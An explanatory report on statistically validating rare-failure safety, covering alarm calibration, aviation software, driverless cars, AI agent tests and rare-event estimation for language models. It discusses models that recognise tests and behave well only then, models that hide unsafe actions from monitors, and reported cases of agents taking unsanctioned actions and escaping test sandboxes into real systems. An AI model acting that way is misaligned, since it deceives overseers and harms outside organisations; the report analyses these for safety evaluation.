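Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common.

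The same term, the total variation distance, applies to every guarantee about an error rate. The probability of missing an unsafe event can't differ between the test and the road by more than this distance. If a test limits an alarm's miss rate to 5%, and the distribution of unsafe events on the road is at a distance of 0.1 from the one in the test, the limit on the road is 15%. The distance adds to ε, not δ, so raising the confidence level doesn't compensate for it. For a monitor like Sentinel, the distance between old and new successful runs adds to the limit on false alarms.

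A given distance raises strict limits by the largest factor. A distance of 0.01 turns a limit of 5% into 6%, but a limit of 0.1% into 1.1%, which is eleven times as high. A tester who used 2,995 unsafe events to certify the 0.1% limit may then have little more assurance about the road than one who used 299 to certify a limit of 1%, which becomes 2%.

The error rate often rises much less than this bound allows. In the earlier example of braking and cutting-in events, the alarm's miss rate rose from 3% to 5% when the mix changed from 90% and 10% on the test track to 70% and 30% on the road. If only the mix differs, the distance is 0.2, so the bound allows the miss rate to rise to 23%.

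The distance is also hard to estimate, and Sinha and colleagues say that nobody can bound it tightly without further assumptions. Estimating it would require a sample of unsafe events from the new conditions, and a developer with such a sample could calibrate on it instead. In practice, the term is useful for deciding which data to collect. Sinha and colleagues gathered their calibration runs with the same controller that the aircraft would later use, stopping each run at the first true fault. The controller therefore adds nothing to the distance, and only a change in the surroundings can increase it. Changing the controller can change which failures occur, as when Feldman and colleagues' drone began to hit different parts of the obstacles once its controller steered around the alarm region.

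The task-driven alarm of Farid and colleagues is a partial exception, because it is designed to detect a change in conditions and its trials come from the new conditions. But a verdict based on ten trials in one day's wind does not cover the next day, when the wind may be different.

### What reweighting costs

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, they can reweight the calibration events instead of using the worst-case term. Each event's weight is its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. For the change from track to road, a braking event gets a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, and a cutting-in event gets 0.3/0.1, or 3. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues added such weights to conformal prediction so that the average guarantee holds under the new mix.

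In the ordinary rule, the new event counts as one of M + 1 equally likely events. In the weighted rule, its share is its weight divided by the total weight of all M + 1 events, and the alarm can stay silent only if that share is at most ε. A new event in which a car cuts in has a weight of 3, so the calibration events need a total weight of 57 to bring its share down to 5%. Their average weight is 1, so the developer needs about 57 staged events instead of 19. A braking event needs only about 15.

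Weighting also makes estimates less precise. Of 100 staged events, 90 have a weight of 0.78 and 10 have a weight of 3. The effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 69. The more the mixes differ, the more the estimate depends on a few heavily weighted events.

Reweighting also requires every kind of event to occur in the calibration set. If it never snowed during the track tests, reweighting their events can't account for snow on the road. Weights also can't correct for differences within a kind of event, such as drivers on the road cutting in more abruptly than the test drivers do. A developer who estimates the road's mix of events from data must allow for errors in the weights as well.

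### AI models that recognise a test

An AI model may be able to tell a test from real use, and may then behave differently. If it does, the test sample can be misleading even if its tasks have exactly the same mix as those in real use. This problem doesn't arise with recorded near-crashes, which are the same whether or not anyone is testing.

Suppose a model does something unsafe in 5% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of test tasks as tests and always behaves well in those. It will then act unsafely in about 0.5% of test tasks. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs 299 tasks without an unsafe action. A model with the same 5% rate that never recognised tests would pass about once in five million attempts. This model would pass 22% of the time, and if it recognised every test, it would always pass.

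More test tasks would only narrow the confidence interval around 0.5%. The total variation distance between behaviour in testing and in use is at least 0.045 here, nearly as large as the rate the tester wanted to measure. The tester cannot detect this difference from the test results.

Reweighting can't fix this either, because it assumes that the model behaves the same way on the same kind of task in testing and in deployment, and here it doesn't. If the tester could identify the test tasks that the model failed to recognise as tests, those tasks might serve as a fair sample. But only one task in ten would count, so the failure-free test would need about 2,990 tasks instead of 299. The tester would also have to assume that the unrecognised tasks resemble real ones in other respects, and that the model doesn't hide when it recognises a test.

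Detectors that monitor AI models have the same problem. If a developer calibrates a detector on unsafe actions from tests, the limit on missed actions applies only to the kind of unsafe actions the model takes under test. If the model conceals its unsafe actions more carefully in real use, their scores are no longer exchangeable with the calibration scores, and the detector can miss far more of them than the limit allows. A monitor that limits only false alarms is also affected if the model behaves more cautiously during calibration than in real use, because ordinary work in real use may then set off more alarms than promised.

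## Validating against rare unsafe events

Most of the limits so far were between 1% and 10%, but designers of aircraft, reactors and driverless cars often need limits thousands or millions of times lower. At 95% confidence, the failure-free test takes about 3/ε cases to support a limit of ε, so a limit 1,000 times lower takes about 1,000 times as many cases.

| Limit | Failure-free cases, 95% confidence | Unsafe events for conformal calibration | Duration of the failure-free test at 1,000 cases a day |
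|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 99 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 999 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 9,999 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 100,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | about 1 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | about 1 billion | 8,200 years |

Conformal calibration also needs more samples as the target miss rate falls. A developer who wants an alarm to miss at most one unsafe event in a million needs 999,999 unsafe events to set the threshold, even though the guarantee holds only on average. With 1,000 events, a lower bound that Luo and colleagues proved puts the false-positive rate at 99.9% or more, so the alarm would sound almost all the time.

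The choice between an average and a high-confidence guarantee matters most when the number of unsafe events is between about 1/ε and 3/ε, because only the average guarantee then allows a useful alarm. That range is 9 to 29 events for a limit ε of 10%, 19 to 59 for 5%, 99 to 299 for 1%, and about 1 million to 3 million for one in a million. A developer with 300 near-crashes would need about 3,000 times as many to use the average guarantee at that last limit, and 10,000 times as many to use the high-confidence one.

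### Software that must almost never fail

The best-known extreme requirement comes from civil aviation, where a critical system must cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion operating hours. Fleet size helps explain why the limit is so strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

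Software does not wear out, and a given program responds to a given input and internal state in the same way every time. Chance enters through the inputs. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, therefore model a program as receiving K random inputs per hour, each of which triggers a fault with probability p. The probability of at least one failure in t hours is then

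1 − (1 − p)^(Kt)

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed to fail on at most one ten-hour flight in a billion. A flight control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so the probability of failure per input, p, has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program that just met the requirement would fail about once every ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies. A single failure would also be weak evidence about the rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the program meets the requirement would take three times as long as the average wait for one failure, because it requires three billion flights without a failure.

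Testing can take much less time for systems that rarely have to act. If the program receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. Butler and Finelli doubt that many real-time systems can benefit, because slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers also have to check whether each output was right.

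### Why repairs and backup programs don't close the gap

Developers usually repair a program as they test it, but extrapolating from its improvement can take impractically long, as can testing the final version. Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth, and the fitted trend implied that each further repair would cut it to about a quarter. At that pace, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the trend continues.

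Littlewood and Strigini explain why such waits are typical. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing each one improves the program less. In the testing records of a command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure was 3.7 times as long after 130 failures as after 40, but reaching the 130th failure had taken nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the 40th. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

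Engineers can also have three teams write programs from the same specification and take a majority vote on each output. The system then fails only when at least two programs are wrong. If each program fails on one execution in a million and their failures are independent, two fail together on about three executions in a trillion. At one execution a second, Butler and Finelli calculate a failure probability of about one in 100 million per hour. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

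Testing cannot establish that the programs fail independently, because that would require measuring the rate of joint failures, which are as rare as the system failure itself. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. An analyst who took that result as proof of independence would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

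The experiments that Butler and Finelli review give good reason to doubt that versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicted. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to inputs that are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else, so it fails on one input in 1,000 overall. If failures were independent, two given versions would fail together on one input in a million, but they do so on one in 10,000. Two collision alarms on the same car have this problem if fog confuses both.

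### What a failure-free record says about the future

Littlewood and Strigini ask how long a program will keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate, which they represent with a particular prior, the probability of a further t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of lasting another 100, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini admit that readers may dispute this way of expressing ignorance, but another reasonable choice would not remove a gap of several orders of magnitude between the hours tested and the hours required.

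An observer with strong prior beliefs can reach a higher reliability figure with less testing. But someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure must essentially have believed in that chance before testing. Experience with earlier products rarely justifies such a belief. If n products from the same process have all met their targets, and the observer started with no opinion about the process, the probability that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has an 8% chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs.

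Butler and Finelli (1993) and Littlewood and Strigini (1993) agree about the arithmetic. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers must either relax the requirement or give up on demonstrating it by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini want to keep using probabilities, because risk assessments of aircraft and power plants use them for everything else. They criticise the aviation software standard of the time for requiring a very low failure probability but certifying programs by good practice and documentation, which can't demonstrate that probability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing, but according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* it also states that such tests can rarely demonstrate extremely high reliability.

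Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after 20 years and found their basic message still valid. By then cheap computers could simulate far more test cases, so the doubt shifted from whether there were enough cases to whether the test itself was sound. Suppose a simulation runs three billion demands without an apparent failure, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the checking program can't recognise failures. If the software would in that case fail on one demand in 10,000, this possibility alone contributes a failure probability of one in ten million, however many demands are simulated. That is a hundred times the limit of one in a billion.

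They also corrected a common misquotation that credited them with a universal limit on the reliability anyone can demonstrate, usually one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They had set no such limit, and they call the idea of one limit for all systems absurd, since some protection systems consist of a few lines of code and air traffic control involves huge networks of programs.

### Multiplying event frequency and false-negative rate

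Designers can avoid the problem by never letting safety depend on a single program. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear power guidelines under which assessors could never assume fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. A plant that needs a lower accident rate has to add separate safety mechanisms. Accidents are also less likely because a shutdown system's failure to act can cause one only when something else has already gone wrong.

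An alarm benefits in the same way. The probability that a case contains an unsafe event which the alarm misses is

ρ × false-negative rate

If one case in 10,000 contains an unsafe event and the alarm misses 5% of them, then five cases in a million contain an unsafe event that the alarm misses (0.0001 × 0.05). The tester can therefore support a claim about this very rare outcome by measuring the two rates separately, which is much easier. Unlike the calculation for voting programs, this one needs no independence assumption, because the false-negative rate refers only to unsafe events. But the unsafe events in the test must resemble those in use, and ρ must be the frequency of unsafe events in use.

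If the tester has a 95% upper limit on both the frequency of unsafe events and the alarm's miss rate, the union bound guarantees only 90% confidence in the product of the two limits. For 95% confidence, the tester can use a 97.5% limit on each. To show a miss rate below 5%, the alarm then has to catch 72 unsafe events in a row instead of 59. To show that fewer than one clip in 10,000 contains an unsafe event, the tester could record 200,000 clips of ordinary driving. If ten of them contain an unsafe event, the 97.5% upper limit on the frequency is about 0.9 in 10,000.

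The tester could instead measure the product of the miss rate and the event frequency directly, by recording ordinary driving and counting the unsafe events that the alarm missed. Supporting a limit of five missed events per million clips takes about 600,000 clips with no missed event. If one clip in 10,000 contains an unsafe event, those clips contain about 60 unsafe events, nearly the same number that the failure-free test requires for a 5% miss rate. Multiplying the two rates therefore doesn't reduce the number of unsafe events needed. It saves work only when the tester can get the events more easily, for example by staging them, or already knows their frequency from years of accident records.

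If an alarm's miss rate is guaranteed only on average over calibration sets, then the rate of missed unsafe events, which is the miss rate times the frequency of unsafe events, is also guaranteed only on average. If the developer knows that the frequency is one in 10,000 and calibrates the alarm on 19 unsafe events, the alarm misses an average of five unsafe events per million cases over calibration sets. But 38% of calibration sets produce an alarm that misses more than that, and knowing the frequency more precisely does not lower this percentage.

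The product also counts only the unsafe events the alarm misses. Littlewood and Strigini note that an alarm's effect on risk depends on its false alarms, its interface and its operators' training too. If drivers fail to react in time to 10% of correct alarms, that adds 9.5 unsafe events per million cases, nearly twice as many as the alarm misses. False alarms can cause such failures. With a 1% false-positive rate and one unsafe event in 10,000 cases, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, so drivers may stop paying attention.

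### Miles of driving

Road deaths are frequent in total but rare per mile, so validating driverless cars is a milder version of the aircraft problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far these cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety, using human drivers in the United States as the benchmark and treating each mile as one case. The table applies their two formulas to the rates they report. One formula is for a failure-free test, and the other is for an estimate within 20% of the true rate.

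| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, 95% confidence | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 400 years to cover 8.8 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish the safety of driverless cars before they go on sale. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which car makers sometimes use for components, would still require about 64 million miles without a death.

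Kalra and Paddock compare these distances with the record of Google's test fleet from 2009 to 2015. The fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and was in 11 crashes, two of which involved an injury and none a death. Seven of the 11 were too minor for an official report. The other four give a 95% interval of about 84 to 790 reportable crashes per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate of 190. With no deaths recorded, we can say with 95% confidence only that the fleet's rate was below 230 deaths per 100 million miles, which is about 210 times the human rate.

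A much larger fleet could support a claim about injuries but not about deaths. Suppose driverless cars have half the human rate of both and have covered 100 million miles. They would cause about 38 injuries, and a count of 38 has a 95% interval of 27 to 52, well below the 77 expected from human drivers. This treats injuries as independent, although one crash can injure several people. The same fleet would have a 58% chance of causing no deaths. Even if it caused none, the upper limit on its death rate would be 3.0 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate.

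A fleet with half the human death rate would usually fail a test requiring 275 million miles without a death, because it has only a 22% chance of driving that far without one. To have about an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive about 1.8 billion miles, with up to 12 deaths allowed. The developer would probably change the software repeatedly during that time, so the early miles would be evidence about an older version.

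Injuries are common enough to count, but testers can use them to estimate deaths only if driverless cars have a similar number of injuries per death to human drivers. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for each death. A driverless car that avoids many small collisions but sometimes fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed could have a quite different ratio, and testers need data on deaths to find out.

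Crash rates are hard to compare fairly because people don't report every accident. Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that put the true human rates, including unreported accidents, at 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. If a company records every minor contact and compares the total with reported human crashes, its cars will look up to twice as dangerous as they should, no matter how many miles they drive.

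Waiting for proof can also do harm. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that driverless cars allowed on the road early may improve faster and save more lives overall, though a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry. A developer who can't show a low death rate before release may therefore still have a reasonable case for a limited release, but that case would rest on a judgement about acceptable risk and not on a demonstrated upper limit on the death rate.

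### Unsanctioned actions by AI models

Companies and governments run hundreds or thousands of tests on AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published an unusually detailed count in its *Incident Report*. AISI reported that in ten of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, across seven models, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

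Ten unsanctioned runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. Even zero unsanctioned runs would have been compatible with a true rate as high as 2.4%, or one run in 42, which is far too high for a widely used product.

The counts differed greatly between models. AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the other nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's.

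| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% to 8% |

The intervals assume independent runs, but these runs were not independent. One agent left behind public messages and reusable accounts, which later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from one sustained line of activity. If this clustering halved the effective sample size, the interval for all 122 runs would widen to about 3% to 18%. The actual reduction could be larger, but the published counts are not enough to calculate it.

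AISI reviewed every run of this evaluation after its security team noticed unusual data transfers, rather than setting out to estimate the rate. People tend to hear about evaluations in which something went wrong, so this rate probably overstates the average over all comparable evaluations. However, the reviewers may have missed some actions in these runs, which would make the measured rate too low for this evaluation.

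The rate was also measured under conditions that ordinary users never encounter. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and it is unsure how far the agents believed they were acting in a fictional test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published in October, describes the tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned evaluations it has since introduced, so the August figure may not even apply to AISI's next round of tests.

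Anthropic found a much lower rate when it reviewed 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs. In three incidents, a model reached the internet from a supposedly sealed test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). That is about two incidents per 100,000 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 6.

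The rate of unsafe events was thousands of times lower in Anthropic's tests than in AISI's, but this doesn't show that Anthropic's models behaved better. The agents in AISI's tests always had internet access, while those in Anthropic's tests could reach real systems only when someone had misconfigured the environment. Anthropic's figure is therefore the probability that a run offered access multiplied by the probability that the model then misused it. If 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had offered access, the second probability would be 0.3%, and if only ten had, it would be 30%. Runs without access can't be used to estimate this second probability, just as safe clips can't be used to estimate an alarm's false-negative rate.

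Safety classifiers, which screen an AI model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, show the same imbalance between the two error rates. Suppose a company checks 10,000 harmless requests and finds that its classifier blocked 40. The false-positive rate is 0.4%, with a 95% interval of 0.29% to 0.54%. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses less than 5% of harmful requests, the company needs at least 59 of them, and the classifier must catch them all. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, finding 59 would mean searching about 590,000 ordinary requests. The company can write harmful requests itself, but real attackers adapt to the classifier, so their requests may be harder to catch.

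Agents also do so many tasks that a low rate per task can still mean frequent incidents. At a million tasks a day, a limit of one unsanctioned action per million tasks allows about one a day. Supporting that limit takes three million test tasks without an unsanctioned action. People can't read three million transcripts, so the developer needs a program to find the actions. If the program catches only half of them, the test needs six million tasks. To know that the program catches half, the developer has to test it on confirmed unsanctioned actions.

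## Ways to lower the number of samples, and what each assumes

Few developers can run three million test tasks to support a limit of one failure in a million. Several methods need fewer samples, some by a factor of a thousand, but each requires the tester to assume something about cases that nobody sampled.

### Importance sampling

A tester who controls how test cases arise, as in a simulator, can make dangerous cases more common than they naturally are and then correct for the change. Suppose natural cases follow a distribution p, and the tester draws k cases from another distribution q, known as the proposal. The importance-sampling estimate of the failure probability is

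(1/k) × sum over the k cases of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if case x ends in failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that q produces 500 times as often as p therefore counts for only 1/500. Averaged over many tests, the estimate equals the true probability, provided that q can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose one simulated traffic situation in 1,000 is a close cut-in, and a driverless car crashes in 10% of those and nowhere else. The true crash probability is then one in 10,000, and estimating it with a standard error of 10% takes about a million ordinary runs. Now suppose the tester makes half of all runs close cut-ins. Each of these has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 5% of all runs end in a crash. The variance of one run's contribution is

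0.002² × 0.05 − 0.0001² = 1.9 × 10⁻⁷

compared with about 10⁻⁴ for an ordinary run. The same precision takes 1,900 runs, a saving of more than 500-fold.

But suppose the car also fails to recognise stopped lorries in fog. These occur in one situation in 2,000 and the car crashes in 60% of them, so the true crash probability is four in 10,000. A tester who doesn't know this runs the same 1,900 simulations. Because half of them are cut-ins, fog comes up only half as often as in ordinary traffic, and there is a 75% chance that no run includes a fog crash. In that case, the tester reports about one crash in 10,000 situations, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2, and can't detect the error from the results. In most of the remaining tests, a single fog crash with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 11.5 in 10,000. The estimates are therefore correct on average, although almost every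 individual one is badly wrong. Reducing the standard error to 10% would take about 375,000 of these runs, compared with 250,000 ordinary simulations.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* calls it "under-coverage" when a proposal neglects part of the failure region. One remedy is to combine several proposals, each aimed at a different kind of failure, which *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) calls umbrella sampling. This helps only with kinds of failure that somebody has thought of or a search has found.

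### Simulated traffic and steered language models

Researchers on automated vehicles call this approach accelerated evaluation. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) skews simulated traffic towards dangerous lane changes. It sets the amount of skew with the cross-entropy method, which adjusts the proposal in rounds. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) scores each run by the shortest time to a collision, and estimates how often that time falls below a safe value in standard traffic. It doesn't verify that the car always behaves correctly, because "correct" is hard to define when, for example, a car breaks a traffic law to avoid an out-of-control truck.

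These estimates depend on the traffic model as well as the proposal. If the model assumes that close cut-ins make up one situation in 1,000 and the real frequency is one in 500, the estimate in the first example is half the true value, however many simulations the tester runs. Testers can check the frequency of cut-ins against recorded driving, but it is harder to check whether a simulated camera fails in fog the way a real one does.

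More recently, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to harmful answers from language models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They add a fixed vector to the internal activations of the model under test so that it refuses less often. They then sample answers from this unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to give it. To avoid under-coverage, they can mix the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original model partway through an answer.

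Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. Estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with those from ordinary sampling with 10,000, and the team estimated that importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed 10- to 20-fold overall.

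The comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹², but 10,000 ordinary samples without a harmful answer show only that a rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁴. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, so even a correct estimate for one wording is a poor guide to how the model will respond to other wordings. The method also requires access to the model's weights and uses another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

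### Multilevel splitting

Splitting replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones. The tester needs a score that rises as a case gets closer to failure, and sets levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to failure at L_K. Then

P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given score ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given score ≥ L_(K−1))

For a driverless car, the tester might run N simulations and keep the 10% that came closest to a collision. The tester then copies these runs, varies the copies at random without letting them become safer than the level already reached, and again keeps the closest 10%. Six steps reach a probability of one in a million. If the N runs at each level are independent, each step adds about 9/N to the squared relative error, so six steps add 54/N. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires N = 5,400, or 32,400 runs in total, compared with 100 million ordinary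 runs. In practice the reduction is less than this 3,000-fold figure because copies of the same run resemble each other.

The method assumes that severe failures develop from milder ones that the score can recognise. Suppose a sudden sensor fault, with no near miss before it, causes as many crashes as the failures that do develop this way. Even if each of the 32,400 runs were as likely to include this fault as a run of ordinary driving, the tester would have only about a 3% chance of seeing it in any of them. The tester would usually miss it and report half the true crash rate.

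Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related method to a language model's partly written answers. At intervals, their program groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, and gives each group about the same number of continuations. If a group has 1% of the total weight and receives ten continuations, each carries 0.1%. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but this is limited reassurance because the estimate in the fog example was unbiased too. Their variance formula shows that precision depends on whether the answers in a group really have similar chances of ending in the rare event.

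### Extrapolating from the riskiest test cases

Importance sampling and splitting work by causing failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that causing many severe failures can be dangerous even during a test. A tester can instead measure how close the system comes to failure in ordinary tests and extrapolate.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a set of test queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set. For each test query they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds with a given harmful behaviour. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. They then extend the line to forecast the highest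 elicitation probability in the larger set.

On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 0.2% for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who saw no harmful answer in testing might still expect one after release.

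Jones and colleagues tested this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. In most of these experiments the harmful behaviour was one fixed sentence, whose probability can be computed without sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. When they instead sampled whole answers from one model, in three cases out of four the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

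The forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test includes the riskiest kinds of query. Schwarzer and Niekum show how the second assumption can fail. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, in which case the line describes only the milder prompts. But 891 prompts in use have a 94% chance of containing at least one.

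Schwarzer and Niekum found the same problem with real prompts. They took user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Jones and colleagues had generated the queries for each substance in a uniform way, which may be why they saw fewer underestimates. They also drew test and deployment queries from the same source, so their results don't cover attackers who adapt.

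Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its highest risk scores follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. A gentler version of the training cut it about threefold on the toxic prompts. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, and recommend checking with measurements not used in training. When they checked 8,064 longer replies per model, the trained model never revealed the password.

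### Estimating probabilities from inside the model

The Alignment Research Center, a US non-profit, has looked for ways to estimate the probability of an output that no search can find. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a simple version of the problem. They gave three small language models random inputs and estimated how often a particular word or word fragment would be the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

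Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that lead to the rare output. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, needs no example of the output. It records the model's internal activations just before the final step for n inputs, and splits each record into a part that makes the rare output more likely and a remainder. Combining every part with every remainder gives n² artificial records, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 runs. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output.

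This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The splitting procedure makes them uncorrelated, but they could still take extreme values together more or less often than independent parts would.

All three methods did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton had first adjusted each method's estimates using the known true probabilities, which a real tester wouldn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) ran the comparison without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it never found an input that produced them, and Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was less biased, but some of its estimates were far too low. They attribute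 this to a mismatch between the real activations and the distribution they had fitted to them.

A cautious tester might prefer the method that overestimates, which performed best in Parulekar and Liu's comparison when underestimates were penalized much more heavily than overestimates. But the size of the overestimate varies, so the tester can't treat it as a fixed safety margin.

Despite these results, Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for failures. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random. They hope similar reasoning could one day expose a model that behaves well only when it detects a test, by estimating its chance of catastrophic behaviour over a very broad range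 of inputs.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs no samples through the network. It starts from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculates an approximate description of the activations, layer by layer. With the same amount of computation, the method beat sampling by a factor of more than 100 in some cases, and its advantage grew as the event being estimated became rarer. But the tests used simple, untrained networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, which are very different from a language model in use.

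### Cheap labels corrected by expensive ones

Sometimes test cases are plentiful and the cost lies in labelling them. An AI grader can label every case cheaply but makes mistakes. Prediction-powered inference uses a smaller set of human labels to correct for these. The estimated share of unsafe cases is

share that the grader calls unsafe − average of (grader's label − human label)

where a label is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, and the average covers randomly chosen cases that people also labelled. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that AI graders are biased and correcting the bias statistically, instead of trying to build a better grader.

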